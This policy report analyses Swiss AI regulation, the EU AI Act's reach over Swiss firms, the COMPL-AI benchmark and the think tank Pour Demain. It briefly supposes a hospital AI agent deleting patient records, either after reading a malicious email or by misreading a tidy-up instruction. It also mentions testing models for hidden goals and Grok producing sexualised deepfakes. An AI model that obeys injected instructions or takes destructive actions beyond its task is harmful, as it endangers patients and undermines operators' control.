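It is harder for her to do anything about discrimination. The software might give low scores to people from certain neighbourhoods, which could mostly affect immigrants. She would struggle to notice this, since she sees only her own result. Even if she did notice, she would have no general law against discrimination by private companies to rely on, since Switzerland doesn't have one. The ban in the constitution is aimed at the state.

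A woman rejected for a job has more legal protection if the reason was her sex. Under the Gender Equality Act, she can demand written reasons and claim up to three months' salary in compensation. But the rule that makes discrimination easier to prove in disputes over pay or dismissal does not cover hiring. If an employer's software rejected 80 of 100 women and 60 of 100 men with similar qualifications, those figures would be strong evidence for her, but only the employer would have them. The Act does not cover age, so someone rejected for being over 50 has less protection.

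The draft could help in several ways, judging from its list of topics:

- **Transparency.** The bank might have to mention the score even when an employee makes the final decision.
- **Non-discrimination.** The law might cover age and origin in private lending and hiring, or make bias easier to prove.
- **Risk assessment.** The employer might have to compare results for men and women before using the software. Data protection law already requires an impact assessment when processing is likely to pose a high risk, but it doesn't require this particular test.
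- **Supervision.** The Federal Data Protection and Information Commissioner and the financial regulator FINMA can already look at parts of the bank's conduct. No authority has the general task of checking recruitment software for bias.

How much of this applies to private companies depends on which version of the convention's duties the drafters choose. Under the minimum version, a person could have stronger rights against a welfare office than against a bank, even if both used the same software.

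### Act early or repair later?

Business associations mostly want as little new law as possible. The main business federation, economiesuisse, welcomed the February 2025 decision and considers many Swiss laws already fit for AI. It opposes preventive restrictions on the technology and prefers narrow changes within a sector once someone has found a concrete gap.

That argument works best when the harm is easy to see and possible to undo. If a delivery robot dents a parked car, the owner knows about it and can claim the cost of the repair, but the rejected loan applicant may never find out that she has a claim. The argument also works poorly for harms that spread faster than a court can act. Raphaël Mahaim, a Green member of the National Council, made this point about sexualised deepfakes after xAI's chatbot Grok generated large numbers of such images of real people, including minors, without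 their consent in early 2026.

Mahaim's motion would require providers of generative AI to assess, before launching a product, whether people could use it to make sexualised deepfakes. If so, providers would have to prevent that use, and a new inspection body could check their work and impose sanctions. According to Netzwoche's *Nationalrat fordert Massnahmen gegen sexualisierte KI-Deepfakes* (2026), the National Council passed the motion in June without opposition and with the government's support. It then went to the Council of States.

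A year earlier the same chamber had rejected a broader Mahaim motion on deepfakes in public life. According to datenrecht.ch, a Swiss site on data law, the government had opposed that motion partly because it wanted to finish its analysis of AI regulation first. The Grok scandal probably helped to change minds, and the narrower text may have helped too. Few politicians want to defend sexualised images of children, so the later vote is weak evidence that parliament would accept advance checks for AI in general.

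Members of parliament have proposed other specific rules. Swico (2026), the IT industry association, describes a motion by Andrea Gmür-Schönenberger of the Centre party to protect children on large platforms and search engines. It would make providers analyse risks regularly and require similar safeguards for generative AI. If parliament keeps adopting motions like these, Switzerland could have a fair amount of subject-specific AI law before the government's own bill arrives.

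Other business groups are working on how people use and understand AI. In September 2026, digitalswitzerland, an association that promotes the country's digital economy, presented early plans for a campaign on AI skills, according to Netzwoche's *Bundesrat Albert Rösti und Digitalswitzerland machen die Schweiz fit für den KI-Gipfel* (2026). Better skills might help a customer recognise a deepfake, but she would still not know why a bank had turned her down.

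In parliament, almost 30 of the 246 members have formed a group on AI under Dominik Blunschy, also of the Centre party. The group wants to learn how AI works in practice before parliament decides on rules. It plans two events a year during parliamentary sessions, plus visits to companies and institutions. Its supporting organisations are the software company Salesforce and SwissAI, an association of AI users, according to Inside IT's *Parlamentarische Gruppe KI formiert sich* (2026). Salesforce has the expertise to help members understand AI, but it also sells AI products that the new law may cover, so the group would do well to invite some of the industry's critics too.

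### Has lobbying slowed the law?

AlgorithmWatch CH, a nonprofit that studies how automated systems affect people's rights, wants stronger rules. In 2024 it published an appeal in which a broad coalition asked the Federal Council to act against discrimination by AI. In an interview with Heimann, *«KI ist keine unaufhaltsame Naturgewalt»*, the nonprofit's head, Angela Müller, blames intense lobbying for the slow pace of Swiss regulation.

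The February 2025 decision resembles what business wanted, and economiesuisse praised it the same day, but this doesn't show that lobbying caused the delay. The Federal Council had for years preferred to regulate technology sector by sector, and any Swiss law could face a referendum. Showing that lobbying was the cause would require more direct evidence, such as a proposal that officials dropped after meeting with a business association.

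The same caution applies to AlgorithmWatch's own influence. Non-discrimination is now on the list of topics for the bill, as the coalition wanted, but the convention has an article on equality, so Switzerland would have had to address the subject anyway.

Some independent experts also prefer to amend existing laws. Researchers at the University of Zurich, including the lawyer Florent Thouvenin, proposed a legal framework for AI in 2021 that relied on selective changes rather than one comprehensive act. The proposal covered transparency, discrimination and data protection, as the government's bill will, but also manipulation and liability, which are missing from OFCOM's list.

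### A citizens' assembly

In November 2025, EPFL and the University of Geneva held a citizens' assembly on AI with 40 citizens. The project produced 20 proposals and included a survey with 734 respondents.

If the survey's 734 respondents were a random sample of the population, a result of 50% would have a margin of error of about 3.6 percentage points. For an assembly of 40 people, it would be about 15 points, so the assembly's vote is weak evidence of how the country would vote. The purpose of an assembly is to give participants time to hear arguments and change their minds, which few people do while filling in a questionnaire.

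This also limits how far politicians can rely on the proposals. Voters in a referendum will not have spent days discussing AI, and may reject something that a well-informed group of 40 supported. The choice of experts and background material can influence an assembly as well. The assembly's proposals are not binding, though the organisers could submit them to the consultation in 2027.

### What does the plan say about the most capable models?

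The government's plan barely covers the most capable AI models. OFCOM left security out of its overview, along with education, infrastructure and sustainability, and concentrated on legal questions, especially fundamental rights. None of the five topics it now lists for the bill is specific to the most capable models. The rules on risk assessment could in principle apply to a model that helps people make weapons, but an assessment designed for loan software would probably not cover that risk.

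In *Swiss AI Regulation Takes Shape*, the law firm Wenger Vieli points out that current Swiss law has few tools against AI risks that threaten society or the economy as a whole. It also asks how Switzerland will treat uses that the EU bans, such as emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. The government's approach leaves room for similar bans, so the firm treats both as open questions.

There is a reasonable case for leaving frontier models out of the bill. The leading developers train their models abroad and could stay out of a small market if its rules became too burdensome. Apertus is currently too weak to pose much danger. Swiss rules might also repeat what the EU already requires of the same companies.

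But the case against a Swiss licence for frontier models is stronger than the case against any rules. Swiss hospitals, banks and power companies will use these models wherever the developers are based, and the government can set conditions for that use. It could also require developers with staff in Zurich to report serious incidents. Reporting would cost a company little, and the government would no longer have to rely on the news to learn about a dangerous model.

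Parliament has begun to take more interest in severe risks, though mainly as a matter of foreign policy. In October 2026, members from every parliamentary group called on the government to put global AI risks at the centre of the Geneva summit (Schurter, 2026, *Bundesrat Rösti will schwache KI-Regulierung*). They want the government to work towards minimum standards for the most capable models. The government supports their motion but opposes Linda de Ventura's, which calls for work on a binding treaty. It seems willing to promote standards without committing itself to binding ones. Neither motion would by itself impose duties on companies in Switzerland.

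### Who would test a model?

Switzerland has no equivalent of the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities, sometimes before their release. The Swiss government has not announced plans to create one.

The Competence Network for Artificial Intelligence (CNAI), founded in 2022, connects people working on AI projects in the federal administration. In December 2025 the government backed strengthening it but left the funding for a later decision, according to the Federal Council's *Bund plant gezielte Massnahmen für den Einsatz von KI in der Bundesverwaltung* (2025). Digital Policy Alert's *Federal Council announced priorities for 2026* lists a possible expansion of a federal AI coordination office among the government's aims. Such an office could find out which agencies use a particular model, but testing whether that model can help someone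 attack a power grid would take specialised staff, secure computers and the developer's cooperation.

Gerhard Andrey, a Green member of the National Council, would like the National Test Institute for Cybersecurity to test AI models independently. He argues in *Parldigi direkt* that AI developers now largely test their own models, and that nobody will trust rules without independent measurement (Andrey, 2026). He wants to follow the example of Spiez Laboratory, the federal centre for protection against chemical, biological and nuclear threats, whose findings are respected abroad.

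The idea is sensible for security. The institute already looks for weaknesses in other people's products, and ETH Zurich's research on prompt injection could help it design better tests. It would need help with other dangers. Spiez might judge whether a model gives useful advice on pathogens, but few people know how to test whether a model has hidden goals. The institute would also have to compete for staff with the American AI companies in Zurich.

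Access to unreleased models may be a bigger obstacle than expertise. Anyone can test a model after its release, but testing it earlier requires the developer's consent or a law that mandates access. Britain gets access largely through voluntary agreements, which companies have less reason to make with a smaller country. Switzerland could concentrate on testing models already in use, especially in critical services, and on checking other institutes' results. This would be much easier to start than a Swiss copy of the British institute, though less impressive.

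Mahaim's motion comes closest to creating a Swiss body that inspects AI models, although it would cover only sexualised deepfakes. Extending such a body's remit to other dangers later would be easier than founding a new one.

### Who would respond to an incident?

The rules that apply to an AI incident depend on what went wrong. If an AI agent at a private hospital deletes patient records after reading a malicious email, that is a cyberattack. Since April 2025, operators of critical infrastructure have had to report serious cyberattacks to the National Cyber Security Centre within 24 hours of discovering them. The centre could then warn others. Its Cyber Security Hub connects more than 1,600 organisations, according to Digital Watch's *Switzerland advances National Cyberstrategy implementation*, which also mentions new measures on AI in cybersecurity.

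If the agent instead deletes the same records because it misunderstood an instruction to tidy up old files, the duty to report cyberattacks does not apply, since nobody attacked the hospital. The hospital may have to inform the data protection commissioner about the lost records. If the agent counts as a medical device, the medicines regulator Swissmedic may also get involved. Each authority would consider only the part of the problem that falls under its own law.

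None of them is responsible for checking whether the same model might make the same mistake in a bank or a power station. A second hospital could lose its records a week later because nobody had warned it. The government could fix this without founding a new institute by having the National Cyber Security Centre collect reports of serious AI failures as well as attacks. The centre already has a channel for warnings, but it would need people who can tell a faulty model from a badly written instruction.

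## How does EU AI law reach Switzerland, and how can Switzerland affect it?

The Swiss government has decided not to copy the EU's AI Act, but many Swiss companies will have to follow it anyway. Whether the Act applies depends on where a company offers its AI and where people use the results, so a Zurich firm can fall under it without an office or server in the EU. Swiss experts can work on the standards, codes and tests that define what the Act's general wording means in practice, but there is little evidence so far that they have changed the rules.

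### A hiring tool in Munich

The EU AI Act covers any company that puts an AI system on the EU market, wherever it is based (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 2*). This includes a Zurich firm that sells software for ranking job applicants to an employer in Munich. A website can be enough to bring a company under the Act. Staub, Eichenberger and Rizza (2025), in *The EU AI Act*, mention prices in EU currencies, local delivery and targeted advertising as signs that a company is aiming at EU users.

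The Act treats recruitment software as high-risk, so the firm must manage the software's risks, examine the training data for bias, keep detailed documentation, make human oversight possible and protect the software against attacks. The European Commission's *Article 22* also requires the firm to appoint a representative in the EU before selling there.

The firm checks its hiring tool's compliance itself, though, and risks a fine if it gets this wrong. Hiring is in Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive uses, and only the biometric systems on that list currently involve an independent assessment body.

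These duties start on 2 December 2027. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them, mainly because neither the technical standards nor the national authorities were ready. It did so through the Digital Omnibus on AI, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect six days before the old deadline.

If the firm sells the first copy of a tool before December 2027, it can keep selling the same version, and the high-risk rules apply only once it significantly changes the design. This rewards companies that release a product early and leave it unchanged. Hiring software rarely stays the same for long, though, and it isn't clear how much retraining counts as a significant change. Tools meant for public authorities, such as the city of Munich, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

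The National Law Review warns companies not to mistake the Omnibus for a general pause, and some duties already apply. For example, since August 2026, if the Zurich firm's software chats with applicants, the firm has had to tell them that they are talking to an AI system.

### The same firm with only Swiss clients

If the firm sells only to Swiss employers who are filling jobs in Switzerland, the AI Act does not apply. The firm still has to follow Swiss law, including the data protection rules on automated decisions.

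A client could bring a Swiss software firm under the Act without telling it, because the Act covers foreign companies if someone uses their system's output in the EU. If a Zurich bank uses the firm's software to rank candidates for a post at its Munich branch, the ranking is an output used in the EU, even though the software runs on a server in Zurich. Both the bank and the firm could then have duties under the Act. The firm would be wise to restrict such use in its contracts, though a contract alone may not be enough if the firm knows that clients ignore it.

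Cross-border commuters are a harder case. A woman in Konstanz, just inside Germany, might apply for a job in Zurich and get a low score from the employer's software. The employer uses the score in Switzerland, so the Act probably doesn't bind the software firm. But the scope rules also mention affected people located in the EU, and it is unclear how far that extends the Act's reach. The question matters more to Swiss employers than to most because so many people cross the border to work.

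### An open model from a university

A Swiss university that publishes a language model for anyone to download could also count as a provider, because the Act's definition includes public bodies and covers models offered free of charge. According to Farrell and Emborg (2025), the European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if it can generate language and its training took more than 10²³ calculations. Training the larger version of Apertus took about 67 times that number.

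The university could argue that the model serves only scientific research, which the Act exempts, but that is difficult if the licence allows commercial use. A better argument is that a free release is not a commercial activity. JD Supra's *The EU AI Act* explains that a model is "made available" only if someone supplies it in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not they charge for it. This argument weakens if a business partner offers the same model to customers.

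If neither defence works, the duties are fairly light. A provider of a general-purpose model normally has to write technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for respecting EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. An open licence removes the first two duties, leaving the copyright policy and the summary. It also removes the need for a representative in the EU, under paragraph 6 of *Article 54 authorised representatives of providers of general purpose AI models*.

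These exemptions do not apply to models that pose systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. The university would also have to test such a model thoroughly, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft and attack.

The Omnibus did not change the dates for these models. Models released since 2 August 2025 have had to comply from the start, while older ones have until 2 August 2027. Apertus came out a month too late for the longer deadline. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information or order a model's recall.

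A company that adapts the university's model takes over the provider's role only if it changes the model significantly. The Commission presumes a change is significant if it takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. For Apertus, that would be about 2.2 × 10²⁴ calculations, far more than a business would need to teach the model insurance terms.

| | Hiring tool sold in Munich | Same tool, Swiss clients only | Open university model |
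|---|---|---|---|
| Does the AI Act apply? | Yes | No, unless someone uses the output in the EU | Probably, if it is available in the EU |
| Main duties | Risk management, data checks, documentation, human oversight, EU representative | None under the Act | Copyright policy and training data summary |
| Start date | 2 December 2027 | None | 2 August 2025 for new models, 2 August 2027 for older ones |

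### What mutual recognition saves an exporter

Swiss manufacturers face a different problem when they put AI into a physical product such as a lift, which needs a safety assessment before anyone can sell it. Under the mutual recognition agreement between Switzerland and the EU, a Swiss body can assess the lift under Swiss rules, and the manufacturer can then sell it in both markets. The manufacturer saves the cost of a second assessment and often doesn't need a representative in the EU. OFCOM estimates that the agreement covers about two thirds, by value, of the trade in industrial products between Switzerland and the EU.

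The agreement does not cover the requirements of the AI Act. Of its 20 product sectors, 12 include products that could count as high-risk if they contain AI, such as lifts, toys and medical devices. Once the new rules apply, a manufacturer of such a product will need an additional assessment by a body in the EU. It will also have to appoint a representative there for the AI and print the importer's address on the packaging.

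In general, the rules for products apply if the AI is a safety component and the product already needs an outside assessment. A camera that stops a lift door from closing on someone's arm is a safety component. Software that predicts which floor people will call the lift from next normally isn't, because the Omnibus excludes functions that serve only convenience or efficiency. But it would count as one if its failure could endanger passengers.

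The Omnibus moved the deadline for AI in products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. It also removed machinery from the products to which the Act's requirements apply directly. Instead, the Commission must write equivalent AI requirements into the EU's Machinery Regulation by the same date. For a Swiss maker of industrial robots, the AI rules will be part of ordinary machine safety law. That could simplify matters if Switzerland and the EU update the machinery chapter of their agreement. If they don't, the manufacturer could lose recognition for the whole machine, not only for its AI.

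### The medical devices precedent

This has happened before, with medical devices. The EU adopted stricter rules for them in 2017, which took effect in May 2021. Switzerland passed matching legislation, but the EU refused to update the medical devices chapter because talks on the institutional side of the relationship had made no progress. The Swiss government broke off those talks that same month.

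Swiss manufacturers of medical devices lost mutual recognition as a result. A company making insulin pumps near Bern now needs an assessment body and a representative in the EU, much as a company in Texas does. If a product contains AI, the AI Act may add less of a burden for a medical device manufacturer than for a lift manufacturer, since the device manufacturer already has to deal with an EU body.

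The episode suggests that Switzerland could not solve the problem just by copying the AI Act. Mutual recognition requires equivalent rules, but the EU also has to agree to recognise them. OFCOM expects that the two sides could extend the mutual recognition agreement to AI only after the Bilaterals III package takes effect, in 2028 at the earliest. The Swiss parliament is still debating the package.

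The postponement has helped Swiss exporters, though apparently not by design. Under the old timetable, they faced at least five months of double assessments. They could now avoid these entirely if the package takes effect early in 2028 and officials move quickly, but that looks optimistic because a referendum is still to come.

Switzerland would also have to adapt its own product rules to the AI Act, which is in tension with the government's decision not to follow the Act. The government could reconcile the two by changing only the rules for lifts, toys and similar products and leaving hiring software and bank loans to its own bill. Swiss assessment bodies could then carry out some of the AI assessments. The European Commission's *Article 39* allows bodies from a country with an EU agreement to do so if they meet equivalent requirements.

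### Standards, the Code of Practice and research

Much of the AI Act is too general for an engineer to apply directly. For example, the makers of a hiring tool must achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, but the Act does not give a percentage. Harmonised standards are supposed to fill in such details. Companies don't have to use them, but authorities presume that a product that follows a standard meets the corresponding part of the Act. Whoever writes the standards therefore has a large influence on what companies do.

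The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write the standards for high-risk AI. Their members are national standards organisations, including Switzerland's, even though Switzerland is outside the EU. Swiss experts can sit on the technical committees, propose wording and object to drafts. OFCOM reports that federal agencies follow the work or take part through committees in their own fields, such as aviation and rail.

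Helping to draft European technical standards is probably Switzerland's most regular way to influence EU AI rules. However, under a 2022 change to EU standardisation law, only national standards bodies from the EU and the European Economic Area can make the formal decisions on standards that the Commission requests. Switzerland belongs to neither, so its experts may have more influence over a draft than over the final vote. The committees also do much of their work in private, which makes it hard to trace a particular clause to a Swiss proposal.

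General-purpose models have a code of practice instead of standards for now. More than a thousand participants, including AI companies, academics and civil society groups, contributed to it between October 2024 and July 2025. Its chapters on transparency and copyright each contain one commitment and apply to all providers of such models. The chapter on safety and security contains ten, which apply only to models with systemic risk. Under these commitments, companies must, for instance, decide in advance what level of risk they will accept and send the EU's AI Office a report on each model before releasing it.

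Signing the code is voluntary, and the Omnibus confirms that it has "limited legal effect" and gives no presumption of conformity. A company can still rely on it to demonstrate compliance. The Commission has said it will focus on whether signatories keep their commitments, while other companies can expect more requests for information. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI signed, but Meta did not.

Swiss organisations could contribute to the code on much the same terms as EU ones. Farrell works for one, the nonprofit Pour Demain. But the companies that develop the models had more access than other participants, because they also had separate workshops with the 13 chairs and vice-chairs who led the drafting. The chairs and vice-chairs decided how to combine the comments into one text, which made their roles among the most influential. Farrell and Emborg's list of them includes nobody from Switzerland,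 but it does include two people from Canada and one from the United States, so Switzerland's absence can't be explained by its not being in the EU.

Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme, also connects Swiss researchers to the EU. The EU restricted Swiss participation in 2021, after the same breakdown that affected medical devices, and reopened the programme to Switzerland from 2025. A joint project can bring an ETH Zurich group together with people who later advise the Commission or write standards. But participation gives Switzerland no vote on AI law, and the 2021 restriction showed that the EU is willing to use research access as leverage.

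Outside experts may soon have more direct work, because under the Omnibus the AI Office can appoint independent experts and auditors to help it supervise certain systems, including chatbots that a company builds on its own model. Zurich's prompt injection researchers would be well qualified. In such a post they could influence how the EU checks a system, which can matter as much as the wording of the rule.

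### COMPL-AI

The most ambitious Swiss attempt to make the AI Act's requirements measurable is COMPL-AI, a set of tests for language models. *COMPL-AI Framework* (Guldimann, Spiridonov et al., 2024) presented it as drafting of the Code of Practice was beginning. The team came from ETH Zurich, LatticeFlow AI and INSAIT, a research institute in Sofia.

The researchers started from six ethical principles in the Act, such as transparency and fairness. They collected the articles related to each principle, translated them into technical requirements, and looked for existing benchmarks that could measure each requirement.

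1. **Telling people that they are talking to AI.** Article 50 requires this of systems that interact with people. The team wrote 74 yes-or-no questions, some of them misleading, that invite the model to claim to be human. The score is the share of questions on which the model denies it. A model that gets 70 right scores 0.95.
2. **Robustness.** Article 15 requires high-risk systems to withstand errors and faults. The tests rewrite exam questions with spelling mistakes or in another dialect and measure how much the model's performance changes. Another test uses consistency checks from Florian Tramèr's group.

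Every benchmark gives a score between 0 and 1, and the team averages these scores for each principle. One principle, human oversight, has no score because the researchers concluded that it concerns the whole system and the people around it. *AI Benchmarks and Datasets for LLM Evaluation* (2024) counts about 27 benchmarks in the suite. Guldimann and colleagues ran up to 23 of them on 12 models, five of which appear below.

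| Model | Overall | Robustness and safety | Privacy and data | Transparency | Fairness | Social and environmental |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.84 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.98 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.82 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.99 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.98 |

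None of the 12 models got full marks. Smaller models generally did badly on robustness, and no model scored above 0.68 on fairness. The researchers suggest that developers had concentrated on capabilities and neglected the rest. The models are now well out of date, so their scores are weak evidence about the models people use today.

The near-perfect scores partly reflect the limits of the tests. Every model got full marks for protecting personal data because the test could not detect memorised data in any of them. The social and environmental score relies partly on software that rates how toxic an answer's language is. Some of the prompts ask for dangerous help, so polite, accurate instructions for making a weapon could score well. By contrast, every model scored zero for marking its text as AI-generated, because none had a built-in watermark.

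### Can a benchmark measure a legal duty?

Guldimann and colleagues state that COMPL-AI is not an official audit and that its results have no legal force.

Averaging scores can hide a weak result. Mistral 7B scored 0.43 below GPT-4 Turbo on robustness, but only 0.12 below it overall, because their other scores were similar. Under the Act, a company can't make up for breaking one legal duty by doing well on another. The Act also sets no pass mark, so nobody can say whether 0.83 is an "appropriate" level of robustness. The answer might differ between a tool that ranks job applicants and one that suggests recipes.

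Some of COMPL-AI's benchmarks don't measure what the Act requires. The Act requires providers to have a copyright policy that includes a way to respect website owners who opt out of AI training, but COMPL-AI tests whether the model repeats passages from copyrighted books. A company could ignore every opt-out and still pass if its model doesn't repeat the text. For interpretability, the researchers had no method that worked on large models, so they measured whether a model's confidence matches how often its answers are right. That is useful, but it doesn't explain why a model gave a rejected applicant a low score.

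The treatment of corrigibility is the weakest part of the legal interpretation. AI safety researchers use the word for a model that lets people correct it or shut it down. The passage the team cites from Article 7 is about whether people can reverse the outcome of using an AI system. This is one factor in deciding which uses belong on the high-risk list, so it doesn't impose a duty on developers. The team did not score corrigibility, because it has no agreed technical definition or benchmark.

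Trying to measure every requirement was still worthwhile, because it showed lawmakers which ones engineers could not yet test. A company can also use the suite to find weaknesses early, as long as it does not treat a high score as proof of compliance.

The suite's code is open, so others can add tests, and LatticeFlow AI has since run it on newer models, including versions of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1. But the Code of Practice came out nine months after the paper, and its safety chapter covers whether a company has set risk limits, assigned responsibility and protected whistleblowers, which cannot be tested by putting questions to a chatbot.

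A Commission spokesperson welcomed COMPL-AI at its launch as a first step towards technical requirements, but neither the Act nor the Code of Practice requires anyone to use it. The researchers hoped to inform the drafting of the code and may have done so, but similar ideas about testing models were already common among the experts involved.

### Does expertise buy a say?

Gabriel Meier, a lawyer at the Swiss firm MLL Legal, argues in Swissinfo's *Can Switzerland steer a safe course to AI innovation?* that Switzerland should stay close to the AI Act, because Swiss companies in the EU market must comply with it anyway. On this view, Switzerland mostly follows rules made by others, and a separate Swiss approach would add work without much more freedom. Many businesses partly agree. They told OFCOM that Swiss rules should not contradict the EU's or go further, but that they did not want Switzerland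 to adopt the whole Act.

The Omnibus supports Meier's description, because it changed the deadlines for Swiss exporters and Switzerland had no vote on it. It also added a ban on AI systems that create sexualised images of identifiable people without their consent. Since 2 December 2026, the ban has covered systems built for that purpose and those whose providers fail to take reasonable precautions against it. The ban is close to what the National Council asked for in June, when it passed Raphaël Mahaim's motion. A Swiss company that offers an image generator in the EU must already have safeguards that Swiss law may not require for years.

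Switzerland can still set its own rules for AI used only within the country. The EU can't make a Zurich employer explain an AI system's score to a Zurich applicant. As a result, from December 2027 the same software could assess applicants in Munich and Zurich, while the EU's AI Act would protect only the one in Munich. The Zurich applicant might still benefit if the software's seller offers one version everywhere, as many will to save money, but no Swiss authority could enforce the EU's rules for her.

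Swiss expertise is most likely to influence EU AI law where the law is vague. Lawmakers had to let people who understand the technology work out what terms such as "appropriate" mean, and ETH Zurich has many such people. Experts from outside the EU can have this kind of influence, since Canadians and Americans helped lead the drafting of the Code of Practice even though their countries have no vote in the EU. But the influence belongs to individuals more than to their countries, and it is limited to questions that EU politicians have left open. A Swiss benchmark could not have moved the deadline for high-risk systems, for example, or restored recognition for medical devices.

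For now, Switzerland is mainly a rule-taker in the EU market, though it has a chance to influence the details. A Swiss proposal that made it into a harmonised standard, or a Swiss test that the AI Office used in an investigation, would be good evidence of greater influence. The standards are late, so Swiss experts still have time to try to shape them.

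## What does Pour Demain do, and can its influence be shown?

Pour Demain is a nonprofit think tank that works on AI policy in Bern and Brussels. It has proposed that the Swiss government monitor AI, interviewed experts in hospitals and energy companies, and helped explain the EU's rules for general-purpose models. It clearly has access to officials and members of parliament, but the evidence that it has changed any law is much weaker.

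### From Bern to Brussels

Pour Demain's early AI work was about Switzerland. David Marti, who leads it, trained in physics and data science and used to work at the Federal Office for the Environment. The earliest publications listed in Weblaw's *David Marti* are a white paper on monitoring AI and an opinion piece in the NZZ, both from 2022 and written with Luca Schaufelberger. In 2024 Marti wrote an article on the Council of Europe's AI Convention for a Swiss legal journal.

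OECD's *David Marti*, which seems to be the older profile, describes Pour Demain as a Swiss think tank, while Weblaw's calls it European. The European label fits its work in Brussels, where Jimmy Farrell is one of the leads on EU AI policy. According to OECD's *Jimmy Farrell*, he previously worked on the AI Act in the secretariat of the European Parliament's internal market committee, and before that advised companies on public affairs. Someone who has watched a committee negotiate a law knows which officials handle which article, which a small organisation would need years to learn from outside.

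Brussels is a sensible place for a Swiss think tank to work, because the AI Act applies to many Swiss companies and Switzerland has no vote on it. Swiss organisations can still meet EU officials. Organisations with headquarters in Switzerland ranked eighth by number of individual meetings with Ursula von der Leyen's European Commission, according to Swissinfo's *How Swiss companies lobby in Brussels and at the WEF*. Large companies presumably account for most of those meetings.

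### Who pays

Jaan Tallinn, the Estonian programmer who co-founded Skype and gives much of his money to work on threats to humanity's survival, is one of Pour Demain's funders. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists $70,000 from Tallinn for Pour Demain's general support, out of about $19 million that the fund recommended in that round. The fund warned that a few of the listed grants might fall through for practical reasons.

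Twelve advisers took part in the round, split into three tracks. None of the tracks recommended any money for Pour Demain. The whole $70,000 came from a simulated thirteenth adviser, whose preferences were the average of the other twelve.

| Organisation | First adviser's rating | Second adviser's rating | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 6 |

If each adviser can fund only one organisation, the first picks A and the second picks B. An adviser who uses the average picks C, although C was nobody's favourite. The real process is more complicated, because advisers estimate the value of each additional dollar, but Pour Demain's result looks like C's. Several advisers probably thought it deserved some money, but it didn't rank high enough in any track to be funded. The Simon Institute, a Geneva think tank that works on AI diplomacy, got $364,000 in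 the same round, nearly all of it from the main track.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund also published suggestions for other donors in *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2024 S-Process Round* (2024). Pour Demain would get nothing more if the budget grew by $5 million and another $40,000 if it grew by $10 million. The fund left out suggestions below $100,000 unless they came to at least a tenth of what the organisation had asked for, so Pour Demain's basic request was probably no more than about $400,000. This suggests a fairly small organisation, though it may have other donors.

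### A plan to monitor AI

Reatch and Pour Demain's *Monitoring artificial intelligence* came out of a workshop in summer 2022 with members of the National Council, civil servants, researchers and business representatives. Reatch is a Swiss think tank that tries to bring scientists and politicians together. The two organisations argued that the government knew too little about where people in Switzerland were using AI, because most of its AI activities concerned the federal administration.

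They proposed to start with a small trial, for instance on software that reads medical images:

1. The Federal Office of Public Health or the cantonal health ministers commission the trial, so that it answers questions politicians have.
2. A university team takes a sample of hospitals and looks for signs of such software in publications, patents and the hospitals' own announcements. If that isn't enough, it sends the hospitals a survey.
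3. The team estimates how common the software is, and the government decides whether to look more closely or to move on to another use of AI.
4. An outside evaluator judges whether the exercise was worth the money.

A second trial would identify what to monitor next, with some preference for neglected subjects. Reatch and Pour Demain pointed out that people already debated social media algorithms a great deal but hardly discussed AI in the power supply.

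The plan was modest, and probably had to be. Companies would not have had to reveal more than an ordinary customer could learn, so the trial might have shown that 60 hospitals used a product but not that its manufacturer knew it missed certain tumours. The two organisations also conceded that Switzerland had no settled definition of AI, and that monitoring a single technology could mean missing developments elsewhere. But even a rough count would have helped the authorities warn other hospitals about a dangerous fault.

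### Hospitals and power companies

A year later, Pour Demain did some of this work itself in a 2023 study of critical infrastructure by Tobias Häberli, David Marti, Nicolas Zahn and Patrick Stadler. The white paper had suggested that an outside organisation could run a first trial without the government and use the results to persuade officials. The study looks like an attempt at that.

Pour Demain's *Navigating the AI Landscape in Switzerland* draws on interviews with experts from 38 Swiss organisations in energy and healthcare about their use of AI. Experts in both sectors expected to adopt AI quickly. Those in healthcare hoped for more personalised treatment and less work for staff, and those in energy hoped for a grid that copes better with disturbances. They were unsure who is liable when an automated decision goes wrong, and they were concerned about keeping the systems fair, secure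 and under control.

Most usefully, the experts said that AI lacked the evaluation schemes and certificates that their industries use for other technologies. For example, an engineer buying an electrical transformer can ask for proof that it meets a recognised standard, but there may be no comparable proof for software that predicts a city's electricity demand for the next day. The engineer then has to trust the seller or design a test from scratch.

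The study covered 38 organisations, which is enough to learn what people in a sector worry about, especially when both sectors raise the same problem. The sample is too small to estimate how many Swiss hospitals use AI or how often it fails, and people who agree to an interview about AI may have thought about it more than their colleagues. The study is therefore better evidence that better tests are needed than it is for any estimate of the danger.

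### The joint demands of 2023

On 30 November 2023, Pour Demain published a two-page list of demands on AI regulation with four other organisations: AlgorithmWatch CH; Digitale Gesellschaft, which campaigns for digital rights; CH++, which wants more scientific and technical competence in politics; and opendata.ch, which promotes open data. According to Digitale Gesellschaft's *Zivilgesellschaftliche Grundsatzforderungen zur Regulierung von Künstlicher Intelligenz und automatisierten Entscheidungssystemen* (2023), the five organisations thought Switzerland was too passive and seemed to be waiting for foreign rules that it would then have to follow.

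The five organisations argued that Switzerland needed its own framework, rather than a copy of the AI Act, because the EU had designed the Act to harmonise a single market. They accepted that the Act would bring important protections. The table compares their main demands with the government's plans three years later.

| Demand in 2023 | Government's position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| A Swiss legal framework, not a copy of the AI Act | Agrees, but prefers to amend existing laws |
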